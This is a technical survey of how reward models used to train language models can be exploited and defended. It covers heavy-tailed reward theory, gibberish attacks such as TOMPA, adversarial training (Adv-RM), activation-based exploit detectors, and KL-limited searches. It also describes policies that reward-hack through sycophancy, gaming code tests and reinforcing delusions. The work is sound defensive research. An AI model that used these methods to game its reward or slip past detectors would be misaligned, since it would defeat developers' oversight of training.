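They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A quantity X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit for every t above 0. Their main theorem is that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

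The proof takes a threshold t and has the new policy produce answers with rewards above t a fraction c/t of the time. That adds roughly c or more to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1 / P(reward > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls toward zero as the threshold rises. Two simple distributions with c = 1 make the difference concrete:

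| Chance that the reward exceeds x | New behavior | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x³ (heavy tail) | above 100, once in 100 answers | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| 1/x³ (heavy tail) | above 10,000, once in 10,000 answers | 1.5 | 0.002 |
| e⁻ˣ (light tail) | above 100, once in 100 answers | 1.0 | 0.94 |
| e⁻ˣ (light tail) | above 10,000, once in 10,000 answers | 1.0 | 1.00 |

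If the heavy tail comes from the error, the extra reward is nearly all error, and the true reward ends up no higher than it started. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, weakening the penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice. They also stress that the theorem only shows that bad policies exist under a small penalty, and that whether training reaches one depends on its dynamics.

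To find out which case applies, they measured the tails of two reward models. The scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked mostly light-tailed. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also ran an accelerated version of GCG against the larger model, Starling 7B, for 1,000 iterations on strings of 133 tokens.

The search did badly. Its best string scored about 2.2, and the chat model's log-probability of writing it was −1,340. That is about 10 nats per token, nearly as improbable as picking each token at random from Llama's 32,000. A policy that wrote the string in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and would raise average reward by less than 0.03. A policy with the same divergence could instead give only answers from the highest-scoring 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's usual ones.

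Kwa and colleagues warned that this wasn't conclusive. There are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and they thought a better optimizer might find heavier tails.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found far higher scores with the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA). It trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning and needs only the reward model's scores, not its weights or gradients.

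A language model trained this way starts out writing fluent text and tends to stay close to it. TOMPA gets around this by having the attacker write an ordinary answer, then replacing each token with another from a fixed table before the reward model scores it. In one version, the table is a random shuffle of the vocabulary. In the other, TOMPA looks up the attacker's token IDs in a different model's vocabulary. Either way, the reward model receives nonsense from the start of training, and the attacker learns which of its own tokens turn into high-scoring nonsense.

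The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The attack success rate was the share of outputs that scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, measured on 800 outputs across 100 prompts.

| Text | Average score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| TOMPA, another model's vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
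| TOMPA, random shuffle | 43.78 | 100% |

A Qwen-based reward model from the same series failed similarly, with success rates of 97.9% and 92.9%. Random tokens scored very low on both models, and the shuffled text averaged −18.15 before training, so the models do not give high scores to nonsense in general, and training had to find particular patterns. When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the attacker repeated names from programming libraries, mixed with scraps of several languages, and scored 43.75, compared with 30.63 for GPT-5's story.

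Outputs of the other-vocabulary attack scored only about 7 on average when truncated to 1,792 tokens, but above 30 at the full 2,048. These patterns would have looked harmless in a search limited to a few hundred tokens.

TOMPA doesn't prove that the reward is heavy-tailed in the sense of the 2024 theorem, because that also depends on how likely an ordinary policy is to write such text. At 10 nats per token, the figure from the earlier search, producing a 2,048-token string would add about 20,000 nats of KL divergence. A policy that used the string in 1% of its answers would add about 200 nats on average and, if it otherwise scored like GPT-5, raise its average reward by about 0.26. The real divergence could be much lower, since language models readily continue a repeated pattern, but a KL penalty of normal strength, which TOMPA didn't use, would probably still keep the policy from using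 the string.

### Penalizing rare behavior more heavily

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1, it is

D_α = 1/(α − 1) × ln(average of ratio^(α − 1))

where the ratio is the policy's probability of an answer divided by the reference model's, and the average runs over the policy's own answers. KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1, and equals the average of the logarithm of the ratio. Taking the average before the logarithm makes a single gigantic ratio count for much more. In the heavy-tailed example above, the two behaviors that cost 0.08 and 0.002 nats of KL divergence cost 4.6 and 9.2 nats at order 2. Chasing rarer and larger rewards now gets more expensive.

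The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), where λ reflects the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, an answer that scores 20 points more than another gets a boost 485 million times as large. Under the order-2 penalty, the boost is proportional to how far the reward exceeds a threshold, so an answer 40 points above the threshold gets only twice the boost of one 20 points above. For tails that shrink like e^(−x^θ), the researchers prove that a fixed Rényi budget puts a finite limit on the gain in proxy reward.

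They tested the idea by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs, which preserves the ranking of answers but makes the tails heavy. A stronger reward model stood in for the true reward. Its scores rose and then collapsed with the KL penalty, but rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. They saw the same contrast when they trained an attacker in the style of TOMPA.

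The second result is hard to interpret. The stand-in for the true reward was another reward model that scored the scrambled text without seeing the prompt, and a rising score for scrambled text is unlikely to mean better answers. The researchers also gave every penalty the same weight. Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger penalty.

### How far these searches bound the risk

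Searches over tokens can use text that no policy would write. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, measure this with perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 100 means that the model gives each token a probability of about 1 in 100 on average. Strings from gradient-based attacks have perplexities of about a million to a hundred million, so a model is less likely to write them than a process that picks tokens at random. At a perplexity of a million, a policy would write a given ten-token string once in 10⁶⁰ answers. Strings that Li and colleagues drew from a judge's own predictions had perplexities between 1 and 100, low enough for ordinary sampling to produce them.

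For this reason, researchers often treat token search as an upper limit on how exploitable a reward model is, and Tiwari and colleagues say theirs establishes worst-case bounds. Strictly, only the exhaustive one-token scan gives such a bound. GCG and the blended search return the best string they found among the kinds of strings they were allowed to try.

Results on the Qwen process reward model show how much it matters what an optimizer can change. The token search could only add text to a flawed solution, but the policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained against the same model could omit the solution. Within 100 training steps, it was answering every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the reward rose to 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero.

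The token search had succeeded against the smallest Skywork model, and its results there gave some indication of what training would find. The trained policy's average reward climbed above 0.8 while its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. On new problems it scored 0.641, against 0.246 for the untrained policy. Rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics cut the score to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The strings of connecting words had exploited the same weakness.

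## Training an adversary to fool a reward model

An attacking language model trained like TOMPA's, but without the scrambling, writes answers that read more like a policy's than most strings from a token search do. The hard part is choosing the attacker's reward. If it trains only on the target reward model's score, it may learn to write good answers, because a decent reward model scores those highly too. Its reward has to separate deserved high scores from undeserved ones, and nobody can read every answer to check.

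### A reward for splitting two models

The method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, called Adv-RM, uses a second reward model for this. If the target scores an answer highly and the second model gives it a terrible score, one of them is probably wrong. The researchers rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the target's score R₁ and the second model's score R₂. The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and earns

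R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T

R₁ − C otherwise

The threshold T is the average score that the target gives to the ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. The constant C is meant to be large enough that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. The weight λ was between 8 and 12 in the experiments. With λ = 10, T = 0 and C = 25, three possible answers would earn the following:

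| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − λR₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models like it | 1 | 1 | −9 | −9 |
| Only the target likes it | 0.5 | −2 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Both models dislike it | −1 | −3 | 29 | −26 |

Without the threshold, the attacker would do best by writing answers that both models score very low, which aren't exploits. The large weight keeps the attacker from favoring answers that both models rate above average. If λ were 1, an answer with scores of 4 and 1 would earn 3, more than the 2.5 for the middle row. With λ = 10 it earns −6. The attacker is therefore rewarded almost entirely for lowering the second model's score, as long as the target's score clears the threshold.

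Many of the answers produced during training are failed attacks. The researchers keep an answer only if its target score is above T and its value of R₁ − λR₂ has a z-score above 1.96. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which that value exceeds the average for the ordinary model's answers. If the ordinary model's values followed a normal distribution, about one in 40 of its answers would pass the z-score test.

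The filter looks for extreme disagreement because mild disagreement carries almost no information about the true reward. In a preliminary test, the researchers used a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for the true reward. Its correlation with disagreement was −0.05 on the ordinary model's answers and −0.70 on the attacker's. Some training recipes subtract the disagreement among several reward models from the policy's reward at every step. This evidence suggests that the penalty is mostly noise until the policy has drifted far from normal text.

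### Why extra training is a weaker attack

The main controlled test used the same stand-in, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers used it to relabel human preference data, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, varying only the order of the training data. An attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's answer above a rival answer but the stand-in scored the rival higher.

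On 128 prompts, Adv-RM succeeded 99% of the time. The obvious alternative, over-optimization, trains an ordinary policy on the target's score for too long. It succeeded 8% of the time when run for three times the number of steps that produced the best policy. A stricter test required the answer to score above average with the target and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average with the stand-in. Adv-RM passed this test 93% of the time, and over-optimization passed it 3% of the time.

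The over-optimized policy mostly wrote good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting. The target and the stand-in agree about most text, so a policy trained to raise the target's score improves for a long time before their scores diverge. Adv-RM's attacker earns a high reward only where reward models disagree. Under the strict test, removing the filter cut its success rate from 93% to 73%, using equal weights cut it to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

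Over-optimization, or training an attacker on the target's score alone, is a weak attack when the attacker can easily earn reward by doing the task well. It worked for Zhang and colleagues, however, because TOMPA's token table turned every fluent answer into nonsense, so the attacker could not raise its score by writing well.

### Attacks on three leading reward models

The researchers then attacked three of the top reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard. Four people judged 50 answer pairs per attack method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged 128 prompts, and their verdicts counted only when they preferred the same answer in both presentation orders. The table gives the share of attacks in which the judge disagreed with the target reward model.

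| Target | Adv-RM, people | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, Llama 405B | Over-optimization, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The attacker had 8 billion parameters and the largest target had 340 billion, so an attacker can be the stronger optimizer without being the larger model.

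Each reward model had a different flaw. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion-parameter one could give high scores to answers with no punctuation. Attacks transferred weakly between the Skywork model and the Nemotron models, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. A developer therefore has to search for attacks on each reward model separately.

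Llama 405B agreed with only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, while people agreed with 83%. The researchers note that adversarial answers may also fool machine judges. The Nemotron model is built on a Llama model, and this shared origin might explain why Llama 405B missed so many attacks.

### Retraining on the exploits

Adv-RM turns each successful attack into a training example without human labeling. It marks the attacker's answer as rejected and an ordinary answer with an above-average target score as preferred. The researchers added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that model too. After two rounds, their attack stopped working.

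Policies trained on the hardened reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on a conventional one. In the controlled test, peak quality rose only slightly, so the benefit is mostly that quality collapses later. A developer who already stops training at the right moment would gain little, but finding that moment requires a reliable measure of true reward.

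Performance peaked at around 1,000 adversarial pairs and fell as more were added, probably because the attacker's answers resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them. Searches that reward variety, such as the evolutionary methods covered later, might avoid this. An ordinary training run took 224 GPU hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round trains another attacker and another reward model, which adds 224 hours, so two rounds bring the total to 672, three times that of ordinary training.

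The attack stopped working after two rounds, but this is little evidence that other attacks would fail. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter reward model to resist several kinds of manipulation and tested each version against all of them. The attacks edited a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one, trying up to 256 candidate edits at each of up to 512 steps. Training on gradient-guided word swaps cut the success rate of such swaps from 95% to 68%. Swaps proposed by another language model, which require no access to the reward model's weights, still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. Combining four training methods made typos, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences less effective, but the language model's swaps still succeeded 97% of the time.

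Even so, partial hardening helped in actual training. Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter policies against an ordinary reward model and a hardened one. A language-model judge preferred the policy trained on the hardened model in 46% of comparisons and the policy trained on the ordinary model in 43%. With a stronger KL penalty, the split was 46% to 40%. The policies trained on the hardened model also drifted less from where they started. The hardened model was still easy to break with a hundred thousand targeted queries per answer, but a policy in training never searches that way around a single answer.

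### Detecting exploits inside the reward model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* leaves the reward model unchanged and trains a detector, called the Auditor, alongside the attacker. The Auditor is a small neural network of 25 to 50 million parameters. It takes the reward model's last layer of activations before the score and outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer is genuine. The idea is that a good answer and an exploit can reach the same score through different internal features, a difference the score doesn't show.

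The attacker, called the Hacker, starts from the same fine-tuned model that the developer later intends to train. It maximizes

R + 0.5 ln A − 0.1 × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where R is the reward model's score. An answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine costs the Hacker 0.05, and one that it considers 1% likely costs 2.3. The Auditor trains on human-preferred answers from the original preference data as genuine examples, and on the Hacker's present and past answers as exploits. A detector that improves too quickly gives the Hacker nothing to learn from. After a warm-up, the Auditor therefore updates only when the Hacker is managing to evade it.

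Once this game ends, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train the real policy on a gated reward, R × A^γ. The exponent γ was 2 for two tasks and 3 for the third. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with A = 0.2 keeps 4%. The multiplication works as intended only for positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward toward zero raises it.

When the researchers also trained the Hacker on the gated reward, the yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Good answers also have a high gated reward, so the Hacker drifted toward writing them. Over-optimization is a poor attack for the same reason.

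The detection test used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model averaged 0.91 on the genuine answers and 0.89 on the exploits. GPT-4, working from the text alone, gave 0.78 and 0.34, while the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21. The exploits came from three tasks. A model can earn reward in the first by abandoning a correct answer when the user objects (sycophancy), in the second by writing needlessly long summaries, and in the third by passing visible code tests without solving the problem. The next table shows results for a policy trained under an Auditor that had seen only one of these tasks.

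| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Sycophancy fell almost to the starting model's 36.2%. Code gaming stayed well above its starting level of 4.2%, even with an Auditor trained for it, but the gate still left it 13.9 points lower than a retrained reward model did. The researchers attribute this gap to retraining being a one-time fix, which a policy can eventually work around.

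The Auditor's protection transferred well between sycophancy and length but poorly to and from code. The chance that it ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit was 0.75 to 0.77 between sycophancy and length, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when one of the two tasks was code, where 0.5 is guessing. The Hacker's cheating transferred more easily. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became sycophantic 58.7% of the time, and one trained only on sycophancy gamed code tests 28.3% of the time. An adversary trained against one reward may therefore be worth testing on others, though its behavior there reflects a general habit of cheating as much as any flaw in those rewards.

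The Auditor needs the reward model's internal activations, so a developer who can only query a grader can't use the Auditor. The reward model also has to stay frozen, because changing it would change the Auditor's inputs.

### Errors that both models share

Adv-RM finds an exploit only if the second model doesn't also overrate the answer. An answer that both models overrate by two standard deviations would earn the attacker 2 − 20 = −18, so the search steers away from shared errors. The researchers acknowledge that attacks may go unnoticed if every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake. Two reward models trained on the same preference data are likely to learn the same mistakes from it.

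Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no method using only the models' scores can fix this. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that model's error. Adding any amount h to the quality and subtracting h from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, along with every measure of disagreement between them. If two models both give an answer an 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and both models may overrate it by 5. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the models.

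Averaging more models helps less than their number suggests. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one audit, four reward models were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.55. In a separate test on grade-school math problems, a small model wrote 32 answers to each problem and the graders picked the best. Averaging five graders instead of using one cut the overstatement of the chosen answer's score by 0.107, but raised the share of correct choices by only 0.028.

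Training can still exploit errors that most evaluators in an ensemble share. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a model on the combined verdict of several evaluators. The model's accuracy on grade-school math first improved, then declined while the combined reward kept rising. It had settled on reasoning templates that most of the evaluators accepted even though the solutions were wrong. An attacker that looks for disagreement among evaluators is therefore least useful to a developer who plans to train on their average, because averaging already dilutes the errors that such an attacker finds.

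### Who supplies the true label

A high score counts as an exploit only if the answer is bad. Adv-RM relies on the second model to judge that, and people agreed with its judgment in 79% to 100% of the attacks on the three leading models. If the pairs for retraining have a similar error rate, up to about a fifth of them could teach the new reward model to reject an answer that is no worse than the preferred one. The Auditor's training has a similar problem, since it treats the Hacker's output as exploits when only 71% of that output may be confirmed.

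When a correct solution is available, a program can label the adversary's outputs. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to corrupt single steps of correct math solutions. A rule-based check compares the numbers, nouns and order of operations in each altered step with those in the original. The generator earns 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a step that is still correct. The −1 penalty serves the same purpose as the second model in Adv-RM. Solvers guided by the resulting reward model were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the best alternative. However, a rule-based check can mislabel a valid step that takes an unusual approach.

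For open-ended answers, some researchers arrange for the label to be known in advance. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, reverse the preference labels in a dataset and train a policy on the result, so that it tends to write answers people would reject. The policy chooses each token from the few it finds most likely, mostly by the reward model's score. Any answer that outscores the good one is an exploit, provided that the policy did write a bad answer. Tamber and colleagues rely on the rule that a damaged copy of an answer should never outscore the original. TOMPA's scrambled text is obviously nonsense, so it needs no judge. These methods get reliable labels by restricting the search to answers that are bad in a way chosen beforehand, so they can miss a persuasive answer that is subtly wrong.

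Using a stronger judge as the source of truth brings back the problem of shared errors in another form. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in such a judge is indistinguishable from an error that all the reward models share, so one judge isn't enough to measure the shared error. Two judges with unrelated mistakes would solve this, but when Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, the rank correlation between the judges' scores was 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The negative correlation means that at least one judge is a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

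## Keeping the search close to what the policy would write

A reliable label shows that an answer is an exploit, but not whether the policy would ever write it. A search based only on the score doesn't account for how likely the policy is to write the answers it finds.

Such a search tends to end in gibberish because readable text is a tiny part of the space. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² strings of 20 tokens, while a language model with a perplexity of 10 puts nearly all of its probability on roughly 10²⁰ of them. Reward models score most gibberish low, but the search needs to find only one large error, and nothing in its objective favors readable text. Even one-token answers can score highly without being what a policy would write. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* also reports that tuned chat models leaned toward common words such as "The" and "A"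 when answering the "greatest thing ever" question, whereas reward models ranked "love" and "freedom" first.

### The constrained objective

The remedy is to maximize the score within a limit on how far the search may stray from the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write this limit as a budget:

maximize the average of R(x, y) over prompts x and answers y drawn from q

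subject to: the average over prompts of KL(q(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x)) ≤ K

Here R is the proxy reward, π₀ is the policy before training, and q is the search, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The first line pushes q toward high scores, and the second caps its distance from π₀ at K nats. With K = 0 the search can only reproduce the policy's distribution, and with a very large K it can return gibberish.

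The KL divergence in the second line is the average, over the search's own answers, of ln q(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x). The π₀ term acts as a fluency penalty, which grows as the answers become less probable under the policy. The q term lowers the divergence when the answers vary. If the search always returns the same string, the q term is zero and the divergence is that string's negative log-probability under the policy, which is 139 nats for a 200-token answer with a perplexity of 2. A budget of a few nats therefore rules out any method that returns one optimized string, however natural the string looks.

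Attackers who want a single string use looser limits, such as a perplexity penalty. This subtracts a multiple of the average surprise per token, measured by any convenient language model. The average can hide a very unlikely token. If 99 tokens have a perplexity of 3 and one token has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity of the whole string is only 3.4, yet the policy would almost never write it.

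Setting a minimum log-probability for each token under the policy itself catches that one odd token. But this floor applies to one wording at a time, and an exploit usually has many wordings. If 10,000 versions of an exploit each have a probability of one in 10 million, a strict floor rejects all of them, even though the policy produces the exploit once in 1,000 answers.

The KL budget handles this case correctly because it applies to the whole distribution. If the policy writes an exploit once in 10,000 answers, writing it in every answer uses at least 9.2 nats, but writing it in a tenth of answers can use as little as 0.6.

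### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This method stays closer to what the policy would write than the other stronger optimizers do, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely.

Its KL cost follows from a short argument. Suppose a fraction F of the policy's answers score lower than a given answer. Best-of-n returns that answer n × Fⁿ⁻¹ times as often as the policy writes it, since any of the n draws could produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the returned answers gives

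KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | KL cost (nats) | Chance of drawing a 1-in-1,000 exploit at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6.2% |
| 1,024 | 5.9 | 64% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | nearly 100% |

Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples, so best-of-n soon needs a lot of compute. Spreading the samples over many prompts helps. The small policy in Lyu and colleagues' study wrote a known exploit about once in 9,200 answers, so best-of-64 on 1,000 prompts would draw about seven answers that contain it.

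The formula assumes that no two answers tie. A pass-or-fail verifier produces many ties, so the actual KL divergence is lower than the formula predicts, but best-of-n also can't rank an exploit above a correct answer. The developer therefore has to check every accepted answer against the true reward.

The same samples can also approximate the best possible search under a KL penalty. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers per prompt and weighted each in proportion to e^(βR), where a larger β means more optimization pressure. The weighted averages estimate the proxy reward, true reward and KL divergence of an optimized policy without any training.

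### What happens to true reward as KL grows

The standard measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and supplied the true reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted the true reward with two curves:

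best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α determines the early gain and β the later loss, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers moving outside the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their true reward held up for longer. The gain from best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The gain from reinforcement learning falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form from runs with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results at n = 60,000.

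Both curves are plotted against KL, but KL values aren't comparable between methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, because some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward. A best-of-64 test that finds no problems at 3.2 nats therefore gives no assurance about a training run that reaches 3.2 nats, let alone 50. Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward works better. Their true rewards then looked similar, although reinforcement learning's was lower at first and later peaked higher.

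Adding a KL penalty to the reward made training settle at a smaller distance from the initial policy, much like stopping early, but did not improve the trade-off between true reward and distance. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depends on the settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the curves to methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

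Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad and colleagues derived one for a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Beyond a KL of about ln(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons, the data can't guide further optimization, which only exploits the proxy's errors. With p = 0.001, 300,000 comparisons support about 6.4 nats, and ten times as many support only 8.7. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew as the formula predicts, though growth proportional to ln M fitted almost as well. These experiments used sampling and reweighting without training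 a policy, so they don't show how much KL a real training run would need.

Gao and colleagues warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately and that their trends may break once models can.

### Starting from the policy's own weights

An attacker that starts as a copy of the policy writes like the policy at first. Adv-RM's attacker began as an ordinary chat model for this reason, but the resemblance fades as the attacker trains. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) preserves it with a penalty. The method trains a copy until a chosen rare event becomes common, while penalizing the copy, token by token, for how far its predictions move from the original's. It strengthens the penalty when the copy's samples become too unrepresentative. For events with probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than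 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. However, it needs a smooth signal that points toward the event, which a test suite that returns only pass or fail does not supply.

Measurements by EleutherAI, a research group, show how much the shared origin matters. The group collected opening words of reasoning that leads to cheating on coding problems. The openings came from a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, a fine-tuned model from another family, and Claude, which was only prompted to write them. Under the studied model, the first five words had an average log-probability of −15.8 when they came from its copy, −28.8 when they came from Claude, and −44.5 when they came from the other family's model. The copy's openings led to cheating 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude's.

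Keeping the search close to the policy requires both realism, meaning that the policy would plausibly write the exploits the search finds, and coverage, meaning that the search finds all the ways the policy would cheat. A KL budget enforces only realism, because it penalizes unrealistic text but not omissions. A search can therefore stay within the budget while finding one natural exploit and missing nine others.

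Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured both realism and coverage in *PosteriorBench*. They drew a billion short answers from a small Qwen model and labeled simple behaviors such as profanity, which gave them genuine examples of behaviors as rare as one in 100,000. They then tested how well methods that use less compute reproduce those examples. KL divergence from the method's examples to the genuine ones measures realism, and divergence in the opposite direction measures coverage.

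No method produced faithful examples with few model calls. On one task, a system prompt chosen from several written by a language model took 19,000 calls, and the KL divergence between the prompted and genuine examples was about 25 nats in both directions. This means the prompted examples were, on geometric average, about 70 billion times likelier than they should have been. Fine-tuning the model on genuine examples reduced the divergences to 3.1 and 4.3 nats but took 3.7 million calls, most of them to find the examples. A policy told to cheat may therefore cheat quite differently from one that cheats unprompted.

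### Searching only over prompts or openings

The search can also keep the output natural by choosing only some of the text and leaving the rest to the policy. Xun and colleagues blended a method's predictions with the original model's for the first tokens, then let the original model finish alone, which greatly reduced the divergence when it was high. However, the chosen opening can lead to an exploit in a way the policy rarely would. EleutherAI found that early in fine-tuning, most of the cheating solutions followed reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so openings that announce an exploit miss the usual path.

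When the search is over prompts, the policy still writes the whole answer, but the feedback is sparse. If a policy shows a behavior once in a million answers, nearly every prompt gets a reward of zero, and a model trained to write prompts has almost nothing to learn from. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* is an earlier example of this kind of search. It fits a model to predict the prompt from the response, then trains that model to write prompts that make the target behavior more likely.

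Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt solved the sparsity problem in 2025 with the propensity bound. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, describe it, the method samples answers from a modified model that shows the behavior readily, then corrects for how likely the original model was to write them. Let p be the original model, q the modified one, and s(y) a score on a logarithmic scale, with 0 for an answer that fully shows the behavior. The prompt writer's reward is

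average over answers y from q of [ s(y) + ln p(y | x) − ln q(y | x) ]

This average is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average of e^(s(y)) over the original model's own answers. If q always shows the behavior, a reward of −13.8 on a prompt guarantees that the original model shows it at a rate of at least one in a million, and a reward of −9.2 guarantees at least one in 10,000. A thousand ordinary samples would probably contain no hit for the first prompt and might well contain none for the second, but their rewards are clearly different.

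The bound gets looser as q becomes less realistic. When q always shows the behavior, the gap between the bound and the true log-rate equals the realism divergence that Xun and colleagues measured, so a divergence of 25 nats would understate the rate by a factor of about 70 billion. A KL penalty also keeps the prompt writer's prompts natural. Transluce, the lab behind the work, reports in a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page that its prompt writers found previously unknown behaviors in several open models, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

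To stress-test a reward, a developer could search for prompts that elicit answers the grader wrongly accepts. The results would be relevant to training only where those prompts resemble the training prompts. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) address a similar gap in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. Because prompt optimization tends to find strings that real users are unlikely to type, they search over categories of user queries instead.

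Natural prompts can expose faults in a grader even when that isn't the aim. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) searched for ordinary-sounding prompts that elicit harmful answers, which a judge scored against a written rubric. The searches often exploited gaps in the rubric. For example, an early self-harm rubric counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. People reviewed the results, and a language model revised the rubric until the judge's verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'.

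Developers can also optimize the policy's instructions instead of its weights. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* rewarded a model for reinforcing delusional beliefs only in users who trusted AI uncritically. After reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning rarely explained why it treated users differently. Prompt optimization instead produced instructions that described the strategy in plain English, and deleting those lines stopped the reward hacking.

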